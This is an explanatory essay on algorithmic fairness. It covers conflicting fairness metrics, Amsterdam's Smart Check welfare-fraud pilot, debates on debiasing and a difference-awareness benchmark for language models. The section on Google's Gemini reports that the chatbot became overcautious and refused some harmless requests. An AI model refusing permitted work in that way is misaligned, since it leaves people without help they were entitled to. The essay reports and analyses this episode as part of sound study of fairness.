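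Data on every applicant might still leave out relevant people. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm with such a bad reputation that women know not to apply. It may hire the same share of female and male applicants, but only because its past conduct has changed who applies. The purpose of the audit determines whether to compare the firm's recruits with its own applicants or with everyone looking for similar work.

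A test can also include too few people from one group to reveal a problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research showing that commercial image-analysis programs had trouble classifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because popular datasets contained few of their faces. Suppose a test uses 1,000 photographs of women, only 50 of whom are dark-skinned. If the program misclassifies 30% of those 50 women and 2% of the others, its overall error rate for women is 3.4%. If the rate for men is 3%, an auditor comparing the two might not notice the problem. In a town where half of the women were dark-skinned, the program would misclassify 16% of women.

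### Unfairness within subgroups

A system can also treat women and men alike on average, and Black and white people alike on average, yet treat people differently according to the combination of race and sex. Suppose 100 people from each of four subgroups apply for a loan, and all are equally creditworthy:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
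| Black applicants approved | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| All applicants approved | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 240 of 400 |

The lender satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, since it approves 60% of applicants of each race and each sex. But it approves white women and Black men half as often as white men and Black women. Because all the applicants are creditworthy, every refusal is wrongful, so the rates of wrongful refusal are also equal by race and by sex but unequal across the four subgroups.

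Checking every subgroup soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, many with very few people. If a subgroup has only 20 good payers, the difference between a wrongful refusal rate of 10% and one of 20% is two people, which could easily be chance. An auditor therefore has to decide which subgroups matter most, and may miss one that the system treats unfairly.

### What happens after the decision

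Most fairness tests cover one round of decisions, but those decisions can change people's prospects. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If the income-based lender follows equalized odds, it lends to 300 people in group *a* with a 50% risk of default and 500 people in group *b* with a 10% risk. The average score falls by 25 points among borrowers in group *a* and rises by 35 among those in group *b*. The lender has equal error rates, but it has made the groups' credit scores more unequal.

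Lending more to a disadvantaged group doesn't always have this effect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that a fairness rule that increases lending to a group is more likely to help if the lender systematically underestimates the group's scores, because the lender would otherwise lend to too few of its members. Whether the rule does good or harm therefore depends partly on errors the lender may not know about.

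Organisations can also create the differences that their models predict. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank with a loan-approval model that passes its fairness tests and an older model that sets interest rates. If the older model sets higher rates for one group, people in that group will find it harder to repay. Their extra defaults then look like a natural difference in base rates, and a new model trained on them may refuse more people from that group. An audit that covers only the approval model won't find that the interest rates caused the difference.

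### Choosing the metric that passes

Because the metrics conflict, a developer can often find one that makes a system look fair. In the earlier welfare-fraud example, a city could publish only the equal false positive rates and call the model fair without saying anything untrue, even though the people the model flagged in group *b* were far more likely to be innocent.

Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing predictive parity, a fairness test that the tool roughly met. Predictive parity has serious defenders, so citing it doesn't prove the company acted in bad faith. But if a developer chooses the test after seeing the results, a reader can't tell whether the choice was principled or convenient. A legally required audit may not prevent this if the developer can choose the test.

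Developers have similar freedom in choosing the groups, cut-off and acceptable gap. An organisation could even change the population being assessed. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) observes that the police could lower a false positive rate by arresting more innocent people and classifying them as low risk. The rate would fall, as it did in the earlier lending example when more creditworthy people applied, but the extra arrests would harm innocent people.

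A developer can reduce suspicion by committing to a metric before the test and publishing the full table of errors for each group. Others can then calculate the metrics the developer left out.

### How fragile is each metric?

An auditor who suspects errors in the records can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how much they might matter. The auditor assumes a limit on the errors, such as that no more than 5% of recorded outcomes are wrong, and calculates the range of true values consistent with that limit.

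In the police example, the model flagged 100 of the 1,000 people in group *b*, and all 100 had recorded offences. If up to 50 of the 1,000 records could be wrong in either direction, the possible values are:

| Measure for group *b* | According to the records | Possible true value |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% to 33% |
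| Positive predictive value | 100% | 50% to 100% |

The share flagged is certain because it doesn't depend on outcomes. The positive predictive value has the widest range because it divides the errors by only 100 people, whereas the false positive rate divides them by more than 900.

Fawkes and colleagues developed software that does this for many combinations of metrics and biases. They checked 14 commonly used fairness datasets for three problems: recorded outcomes that are poor substitutes for the real ones, people missing from the data, and outcomes affected by the organisation's other policies. Every dataset had at least one problem, and about 60% had all three.

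The researchers then trained three kinds of model on these datasets to satisfy various fairness criteria and calculated how large the true gaps could be. Demographic parity was the most robust metric and predictive parity the most fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than either error rate alone, because they scored it by whichever error rate had the larger gap. Even small biases in the data could make a result uninformative. For one model that satisfied equalized odds on census data, they allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. This was enough for the possible gap to reach its maximum.

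These are worst cases, and the true gaps may be much smaller. Robustness alone is also not a reason to prefer demographic parity, because a hospital can know exactly how many people it tests from each group without knowing whether they are the people who need testing.

Sensitivity analysis can itself give false security. When Fawkes and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, the results changed depending on whether they assumed that errors came from undetected reoffending or from false convictions. Adding an assumption about what caused the recording errors narrowed the possible false negative rates to a single value. If that assumption is wrong, the single value is worse than a range. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see which later ones change the result.

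### Causal and counterfactual fairness

Since observational metrics can't distinguish the profiling lender from the income-based one, some researchers define fairness in terms of causes. One such definition is counterfactual fairness, the criterion in Amsterdam's fairness tree that compares a person's prediction with the one they would get if they belonged to another group. According to *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a prediction fails this test if any of its variables is sensitive to the protected attribute. If belonging to group *a* lowers people's incomes, the income-based lender therefore fails the test when it is applied strictly, as the profiling lender does.

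Resolving variables allow a more moderate judgment. Someone who accepts income as a resolving variable can object to the profiling lender but not to the income-based one. Someone who thinks employers' discrimination caused the income gap may reject income as a resolving variable. The two people could agree about every cause and still disagree about which influences are acceptable.

A more basic objection is that nobody can switch a person's race or sex the way a medical trial can switch a drug for a placebo. Suppose a lender wants to know what score a Black applicant would receive if she were white. If it imagines her with the same income, school and neighbourhood, it leaves out much of how race may have affected her life. If it changes those too, it describes someone with a different history, and it is unclear whether that person is still the applicant.

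Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are hard even to conceptualize for an individual. They suggest studying proxies instead, such as names or the languages people speak at home. A lender can change the name on an application and see whether the score changes. This gives a definite answer about the effect of the name, but leaves out any effect race may have had on the applicant's income.

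Deleting a proxy is enough to remove its influence only if it doesn't affect the other features. Suppose each unit of a proxy P raises another feature X by an amount β. In a linear model, the developer can remove P's influence by replacing X with:

X − βP

The model therefore needs P as an input to cancel P's effect. The developer also needs to know β, and an ordinary regression of X on P can give the wrong value if the protected attribute affects both X and P.

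All of these methods need a correct causal graph, but several graphs may fit the same data. People who disagree about fairness may therefore disagree about the graph. That can still be an improvement, because a graph makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them with evidence about, for example, how employers set wages.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, in a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to causal definitions for a different reason. They show that if a college wants its students to be both academically prepared and diverse, several popular definitions of fairness, including causal ones, would typically leave it with a class that was less prepared and less diverse than one it could have admitted. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. This objection is strong for anyone who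 judges admissions policies by their results, but weaker for someone who believes that applicants have a right not to be judged by their race, whatever the results.

### What observational metrics are still good for

Most of these criticisms apply to treating a metric as proof of fairness or as a rule that every system must satisfy, but metrics can still help people find problems. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot see a model's workings or training data, so comparing scores with outcomes may be the only test available. ProPublica could not inspect how COMPAS calculated its scores, but the gap it found led other researchers to look for the causes.

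Observational metrics are most informative when the outcome is well measured and the test covers the people the system will serve. If a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's in a large, varied set of photographs, the developer has a clear fault to fix. A gap in rearrest predictions is harder to interpret, because it might come from policing, real differences in behavior, or the model.

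Testing against a better outcome can also be more useful than choosing a more sophisticated metric. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health algorithm with only an ordinary calibration check, by running it on chronic conditions instead of costs.

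## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud model?

In 2023 the City of Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), which selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had worked on it since 2019 and taken unusual care to make it fair. Its staff chose a definition of fairness, found that the model was biased against migrants, and corrected it. When they used the corrected model on live applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often instead, and the city ended the project.

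### Earlier Dutch scandals

Dutch authorities had already done serious harm with similar models. The national government used an algorithm to find fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. According to Çapkurt's *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025), the model could select people by nationality. Officials who checked the cases it flagged as high-risk didn't know why it had selected them, and some later said they may have searched extra carefully for evidence to confirm the score.

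Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients for fraud risk from 2017 to 2021, according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*. Journalists later found that the score was biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to check for such bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account of Smart Check by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam had used an older tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

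### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first selection so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

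The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

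The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation-worthy", which is much looser than proven fraud and could cover an honest mistake on a form. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had too readily judged foreigners' applications suspicious, the model would learn to do the same. The training data were also unrepresentative, because more than 50% of the cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

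### The recipients' council objects

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. City staff had presented the plan to the council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, in autumn 2021.

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account of the consultation, says the council gave valuable input. The council had objected that treating someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

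In response, the city removed age and some other variables from the model and continued. This addressed the complaint about age but not the question of whether to build the model at all. The city listed Smart Check in a public register and told applicants about it on the application form, but city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have won over the Participation Council.

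### A definition of fairness and a first test

The city compared groups by their *false positive share*, the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials chose this measure from the city's fairness tree because an unjustified investigation is harmful, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken, because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

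The choice made a difference, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

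By the city's definition, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. By the false discovery rate, it was biased against Dutch ones.

The percentages also imply different base rates. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.9% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, so about 40% of the non-Dutch group did not warrant it. The other 60% were labelled as warranting investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. A model that wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group would have met the city's definition of fairness, but a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

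The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

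The city then ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was harder on vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't remove the bias, so they used a version of the reweighing method described earlier to change how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labeled "investigation-worthy", they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

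This worked on the city's chosen measure, as the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but it still included this claim in September 2025, two years after the pilot.

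The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also put full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, at a greater disadvantage. The city hadn't included parents in its bias analysis, and it didn't try to correct the gap between men and women.

Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off between fairness definitions by calling it mathematically guaranteed. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, though reweighting alone was unlikely to do so.

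Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole wouldn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on real applications in 2023. Its own documents date the pilot from April, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). According to Çapkurt, staff then went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application and either passed it to an enforcement specialist or returned it to the ordinary process.

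This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children.

Accounts differ on how much better the model was than the old process. Lighthouse Reports says it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one, but Openresearch.amsterdam says it appeared to perform better and produced fewer false positives. Neither claim is very secure, because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with.

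Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, although de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

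The city's official reason was that it couldn't rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had approved the project, objects that nobody ever can. The city couldn't have ruled out bias in its caseworkers' decisions either. She thinks the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the unwanted kinds.

### Why did the bias change direction?

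Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent it tests to run and got back totals for each group. Any explanation of the pilot has to rest on these totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind that its reporters know of. When the city reran its analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though they led to the same conclusions.

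The model flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Its scores were therefore too high for ordinary applicants, and too many of them scored above the cut-off of 0.56. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the model wrongly flagged more Dutch people than foreigners.

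Chance may explain part of the reversal, because 408 flags are few to divide between groups. If 240 of them were mistaken and equal numbers of women and men had applied, a 22% gap would mean 132 wrongly flagged women and 108 wrongly flagged men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag either sex would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The 240 and the equal split are invented, but anyone can repeat the calculation with the real totals, which Lighthouse Reports published. Chance is less likely to have reversed the gaps for both sex and nationality, unless the two are connected, for instance because most of the wrongly flagged women were Dutch.

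The reweighting is an obvious possible cause of the change in nationality bias, since it pushed the model in that direction. But it doesn't explain the change on its own, because the reweighted model had shown almost no such bias in the earlier test. It also wasn't aimed at the gap between men and women, which reversed too. The correction may have been about right for the older applications and too strong for the new ones.

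That would mean the applicants had changed. The model learned from people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, and the first test used applications that were more than a year old by the time of the pilot. As earlier examples showed, a model's error rates depend on who applies, so the gap between groups can change even when the model stays the same. Running the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications would help separate the effect of the correction from the effect of new applicants. Lighthouse Reports' written analysis instead compares the reweighted model in the pilot with the original model in the earlier test, so both the model and the applicants differ.

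The labels could explain all of this, because a "false positive" in these tests is a flag that a member of staff judged unnecessary. In the first test, staff re-examined applications knowing that their decisions would have no consequences. In the pilot, their decisions affected real people, and they used a checklist that drew on the model's three most important data points. If they judged some groups more strictly in one setting than in the other, the measured bias could change even if the model and the applicants stayed the same. The totals can't show whether this happened. To find out, the city would have needed several people to judge the same files independently, without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality.

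The evidence therefore indicates that the cut-off problem and the reversal were separate, and that reweighting alone is unlikely to have caused the reversal. It doesn't show how much of the reversal was due to chance, new applicants or inconsistent judgments by staff.

### Did the safeguards work?

One view is that the project ended as it should have. The city tested the model before using it, found a bias, tried to fix it, ran a limited trial and stopped when the results were poor. Rotterdam had used its model for years without any such test. Amsterdam also let journalists examine its failure, so other cities can learn from it.

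This view is harder to accept because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. The city has since abolished the council by repealing the ordinance that set it up (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

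De Zwart draws a different lesson. He told reporters that the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he advised the city to end the project because the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and the city hadn't shown a need for it that justified that risk. Amnesty International (2023) argues that experience shows such systems are virtually impossible to build without bias. In June 2026 it called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and urged authorities to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited systems for government ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions.

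The Participation Council's argument about proportion is stronger than the claim that no model can be free of bias, since caseworkers can't be free of bias either. If 3% of the 1,582 applications in the pilot were fraudulent, about 47 were. Even if the model caught all of them, nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged were not committing fraud. Some had presumably made honest mistakes that could have left them in debt later, and the city wanted to catch those too. But it could have helped people fill in their forms without treating them as suspects. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact residents personally.

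De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A model with that aim would do less harm when it picked the wrong person, but a helpful aim is not enough by itself. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used a model to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the agency still hasn't put the model in the public register, and the national audit office found in 2025 that colleagues who investigate misuse could read the advisers' notes. Parents who accept help may be giving evidence to fraud investigators without knowing it.

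## Should bias always be removed?

Removing a bias doesn't always improve a machine-learning system, because a system biased by one standard may be unbiased by another. Danks and London distinguish statistical standards, such as the true figure for a population, from moral norms and legal ones, such as a ban on using certain information.

Danks and London illustrate the difference between statistical and moral bias with US job figures, in which women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are statistically biased relative to the whole population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what a just distribution of jobs would look like and on how the gap arose. Danks and London find the engineering figure more suspicious because employers have a history of discriminating against women and not against men.

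Sometimes every available option is biased by some standard. If sex helps to predict an outcome but the law forbids using it, developers must either break the law or accept worse predictions. Danks and London also describe a harder case, in which sex correlates with a trait that predicts job performance. Nobody would object to an employer using the trait itself, but it is hard to measure. Danks and London leave open whether the employer may use sex as a stand-in.

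### When the association is true and useful

Some biased associations contain information that a system needs. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured associations in word embeddings. The embeddings linked flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. They also linked European American names with pleasant words more strongly than they did African American names. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's link with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women. Harmless preferences, racial prejudice and labour statistics had all entered the embeddings in the same way, from the same text.

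Caliskan and colleagues favoured awareness of bias over blindness to it. Erasing an association changes how a program represents the world, but the concern is how the program acts on that representation. For example, a moderation program with no trace of a stereotype may fail to recognise an insult that relies on it.

Removing only the prejudice is also difficult. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, describes stereotypes and facts about gender as entangled in these models. It cites earlier experiments in which debiasing damaged factual knowledge of gender, such as which words refer to women. Some methods try to prevent this by exempting words that are gendered by definition.

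In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) argue that developers of language models face a dilemma. A model that accurately reflects how people use language will reproduce their sexism and racism, and may spread them. A debiased model avoids this but withholds information that people may need, including evidence of the sexism and racism. They compare the debiased model to an imaginary camera that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur the face of a man robbing a shop, so the police could not identify him.

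They propose leaving the model alone where possible and correcting its outputs, because the right correction depends on the task. If someone dictates a sexist sentence, a speech-recognition program should transcribe it, and a translation program should translate it. A photo-captioning program's output is less constrained, since many captions fit any picture, and it should never produce a sexist one. A chatbot's output is the least constrained, and it should not offer the sentence as its own advice.

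The dilemma arises only when accuracy causes the bias, and often it doesn't. Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate a Turkish text about John's brother, who is a nurse. The program wrote "She is a nurse," following the stereotype instead of a fact stated in the previous sentence. The translation was biased and wrong, so fixing it wouldn't reduce accuracy.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a similar point about large language models in 2021, arguing that text from the internet overrepresents some groups and leaves out others. If so, a model trained on it doesn't reflect how people in general use language, and a developer can't defend its biases as accurate. Deery and Bailey accept this but point out that a model trained on everything anyone had ever written would still associate nurses with women.

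### When one bias offsets another

Statisticians often add bias on purpose. Suppose a small hospital performs an operation on four patients and two die, while the national death rate is 5%. The hospital's raw death rate is 50%, but with four patients that may be bad luck. A statistician would usually pull the estimate towards 5%. The adjusted estimate is biased in the technical sense, since it would be off on average for a hospital that really was unusual. But it is typically closer to the truth than the raw rate.

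Danks and London extend this idea to moral standards. An algorithm that allocates healthcare affects how healthy people will be in future, so training it on today's figures may preserve an injustice. A developer might deliberately train it on data that reflects a fairer distribution. The algorithm would then be statistically biased but unbiased by the developer's moral standard. A developer can also be justified in deliberately adding a bias elsewhere in the system to cancel out a known flaw in the data.

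Using race in a medical prediction can help correct for racial differences in data quality. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied predictions of bowel cancer for 77,836 adults in the southern United States. A family history of the disease predicted cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones, plausibly because their family histories were recorded less completely. A model that left out race therefore underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

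Offsetting a bias requires knowing its size and direction, and both can change. If clinics started recording family histories equally well for everyone, a fixed adjustment for race could introduce new errors. Amsterdam's reweighted fraud model had rates that were nearly equal in one test but unequal in the next.

### Does debiasing add bias?

Some critics think that "debiasing" is a misleading name. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has argued that much of what people call debiasing an algorithm means adding bias to it. Poe and El Mestari (2023) develop this argument in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*. They write that bias in ordinary statistics is a departure from the true value, but in fair machine learning it has come to mean a departure from similar results for different groups. Researchers who use the second meaning therefore call accurate results biased when the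 true values differ between groups.

In the lender example from earlier sections, 50% of group *a* and 20% of group *b* would default, so even a perfect model would violate demographic parity. If the lender reached parity by flagging more people in group *b*, it would have to refuse 300 people who would have repaid. Poe and El Mestari conclude that machine learning is least useful where the demand for fairness is greatest. They argue that the further a developer moves the results from the data, the more a simple quota could do the same job.

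Statistical language can hide a value judgment. Nobody can infer from default rates alone that the rates ought to be equal. This is a reason to state which standard a system violates, as Danks and London recommend. It is not a reason to prefer the statistical standard, because the rule that a lender should follow the data regardless of the result is also a value judgment.

Their broader argument has several weaknesses. They claim that fair machine learning has only one idea of fairness, similar outcomes for groups. Yet a perfect model satisfies equalized odds however much the groups differ, so the true values don't count as biased under that criterion. A quota is also a poor substitute for a model. It sets how many people from each group should get a loan, but the lender still needs a way to pick the applicants most likely to repay.

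Poe and El Mestari recommend a more representative sample or a better model to fix inaccurate results. Neither would have fixed the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, because it already had a large sample and predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. Changing what it predicted made it less biased against Black patients and more accurate about who was ill. In cases like this, debiasing removes a statistical bias as well as a moral one.

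### Why accuracy may not be enough

Judging someone by an accurate generalisation can still wrong them. The philosopher Rima Basu, whom Deery and Bailey quote, considers a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a good guide to who works there. Suppose 90 of the 100 Black people at a club's dinner are waiters and 10 are guests. Someone who assumes every Black person there is a waiter will be right nine times out of ten. But the ten Black guests will all have to explain that they aren't there to serve, and no white guest will. Basu thinks the assumption is morally wrong even though the evidence supports it.

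One response is that morality should govern only what we do and leave what we believe to the evidence. The diner can think a stranger is probably a waiter and still ask politely before ordering a drink. This works for many AI systems, since a program can store an association without acting on it. It helps less when the prediction is itself the action, as when a website decides which job advertisement to show.

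Predictions can also help cause the patterns they predict. Suppose 80% of engineers are men, and a jobs website therefore shows 800 of its 1,000 engineering advertisements to men and the rest to women. If 5% of each group applies, the website gets 40 male applicants and 10 female applicants. Its next model correctly learns that 80% of applicants are men, but this is because the website showed men 80% of the advertisements. Deery and Bailey describe a similar loop for language models. A model learns a stereotype from some writers and repeats it to many more readers, who then write text that trains later models.

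A model's predictions can therefore change the facts they are based on. When they do, an accurate model describes the past better than it describes what would happen under a different policy. If the website had shown 500 advertisements to each sex, 25 men and 25 women would have applied. Weather forecasts do not change the weather, so their developers can reasonably aim for accuracy alone.

Finally, "accurate" often means that a prediction matches the records, which may contain label bias or reflect the results of injustice, as when unfairly low pay causes defaults. Accurately predicting a default can help the lender, and can protect the borrower from a ruinous loan, but it doesn't show that the borrower deserves worse terms.

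### Google's images of Nazi soldiers

In February 2024, Google's attempt to debias its chatbot Gemini went wrong in public. Image generators often show white men when a user asks for someone such as a doctor. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but users soon found that it did so even when this made no sense. When asked for German soldiers in 1943, it produced images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew some of America's founding fathers as people of colour.

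Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within weeks of introducing the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that the tuning meant to show a range of people had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The aim was reasonable for many requests. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor hasn't specified race or sex, and a hundred pictures of only white men would be a poor answer. A request for German soldiers in 1943 specifies a time and place that limit who should appear. A rule that ignores this difference improves the first answer but worsens the second. The episode also complicates the advice to correct outputs instead of models, since developers can correct outputs indiscriminately too.

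### Measuring difference awareness

Gemini lacked difference awareness, the ability to recognise when group differences matter. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built tests for this ability. They first reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that ignored group membership could score perfectly on 32.

They sort fairness tests into three kinds:

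- *Descriptive* tests ask about the world as it is, for example which religious group faces persecution in a country.
- *Normative* tests ask how the world should be, for example who should get a loan. The test's designers have to commit themselves to a value, and other people may reject it.
- *Correlation* tests look for associations without specifying which of these the answer should reflect. One such test compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

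More than half of the existing benchmarks included correlation tests. Wang and colleagues left them out of their own set because such tests don't specify what a good answer would be. A model that links women with shopping may be repeating a stereotype, but a model also needs to know about that link to recognise the stereotype.

Their set has eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, or 16,000 in all:

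| Benchmark | Kind | What a typical question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has a larger share of Christians? |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in a job? |
| Law | Descriptive | Could a synagogue hire only from one religious group? |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has a better claim to asylum? |
| Assumptions | Normative | Which assumption about two people is more harmful? |
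| Offensive phrases | Normative | Is a joke worse about Africans or about Europeans? |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Should a profession try to recruit more of one group? |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party? |

In each benchmark, the right answer to 1,000 questions distinguishes between two groups, and the right answer to the other 1,000 treats them alike. The difference-awareness score is the share of the first 1,000 that a model gets right. A second score, *contextual awareness*, checks that the model doesn't see differences everywhere:

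correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly distinguishes between the groups in 200 of the second 1,000. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. Random guessing would score about 33% on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1, or almost completely fair, on two popular older benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

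The researchers then gave three of the larger models instructions that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias. One instruction was to make sure the answer was unbiased and didn't rely on stereotypes. Another included a warning that taking protected characteristics into account was illegal. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on the normative benchmarks, but some models also replaced correct factual answers with wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was when told to be fair.

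The asylum benchmark was the exception. Wang and colleagues suspect that telling models to be less biased encouraged them to choose a group that could claim asylum instead of denying it to both. When the researchers tried instructions that encouraged difference awareness, difference awareness scores rose on the normative benchmarks, but contextual awareness generally fell because the models also started to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

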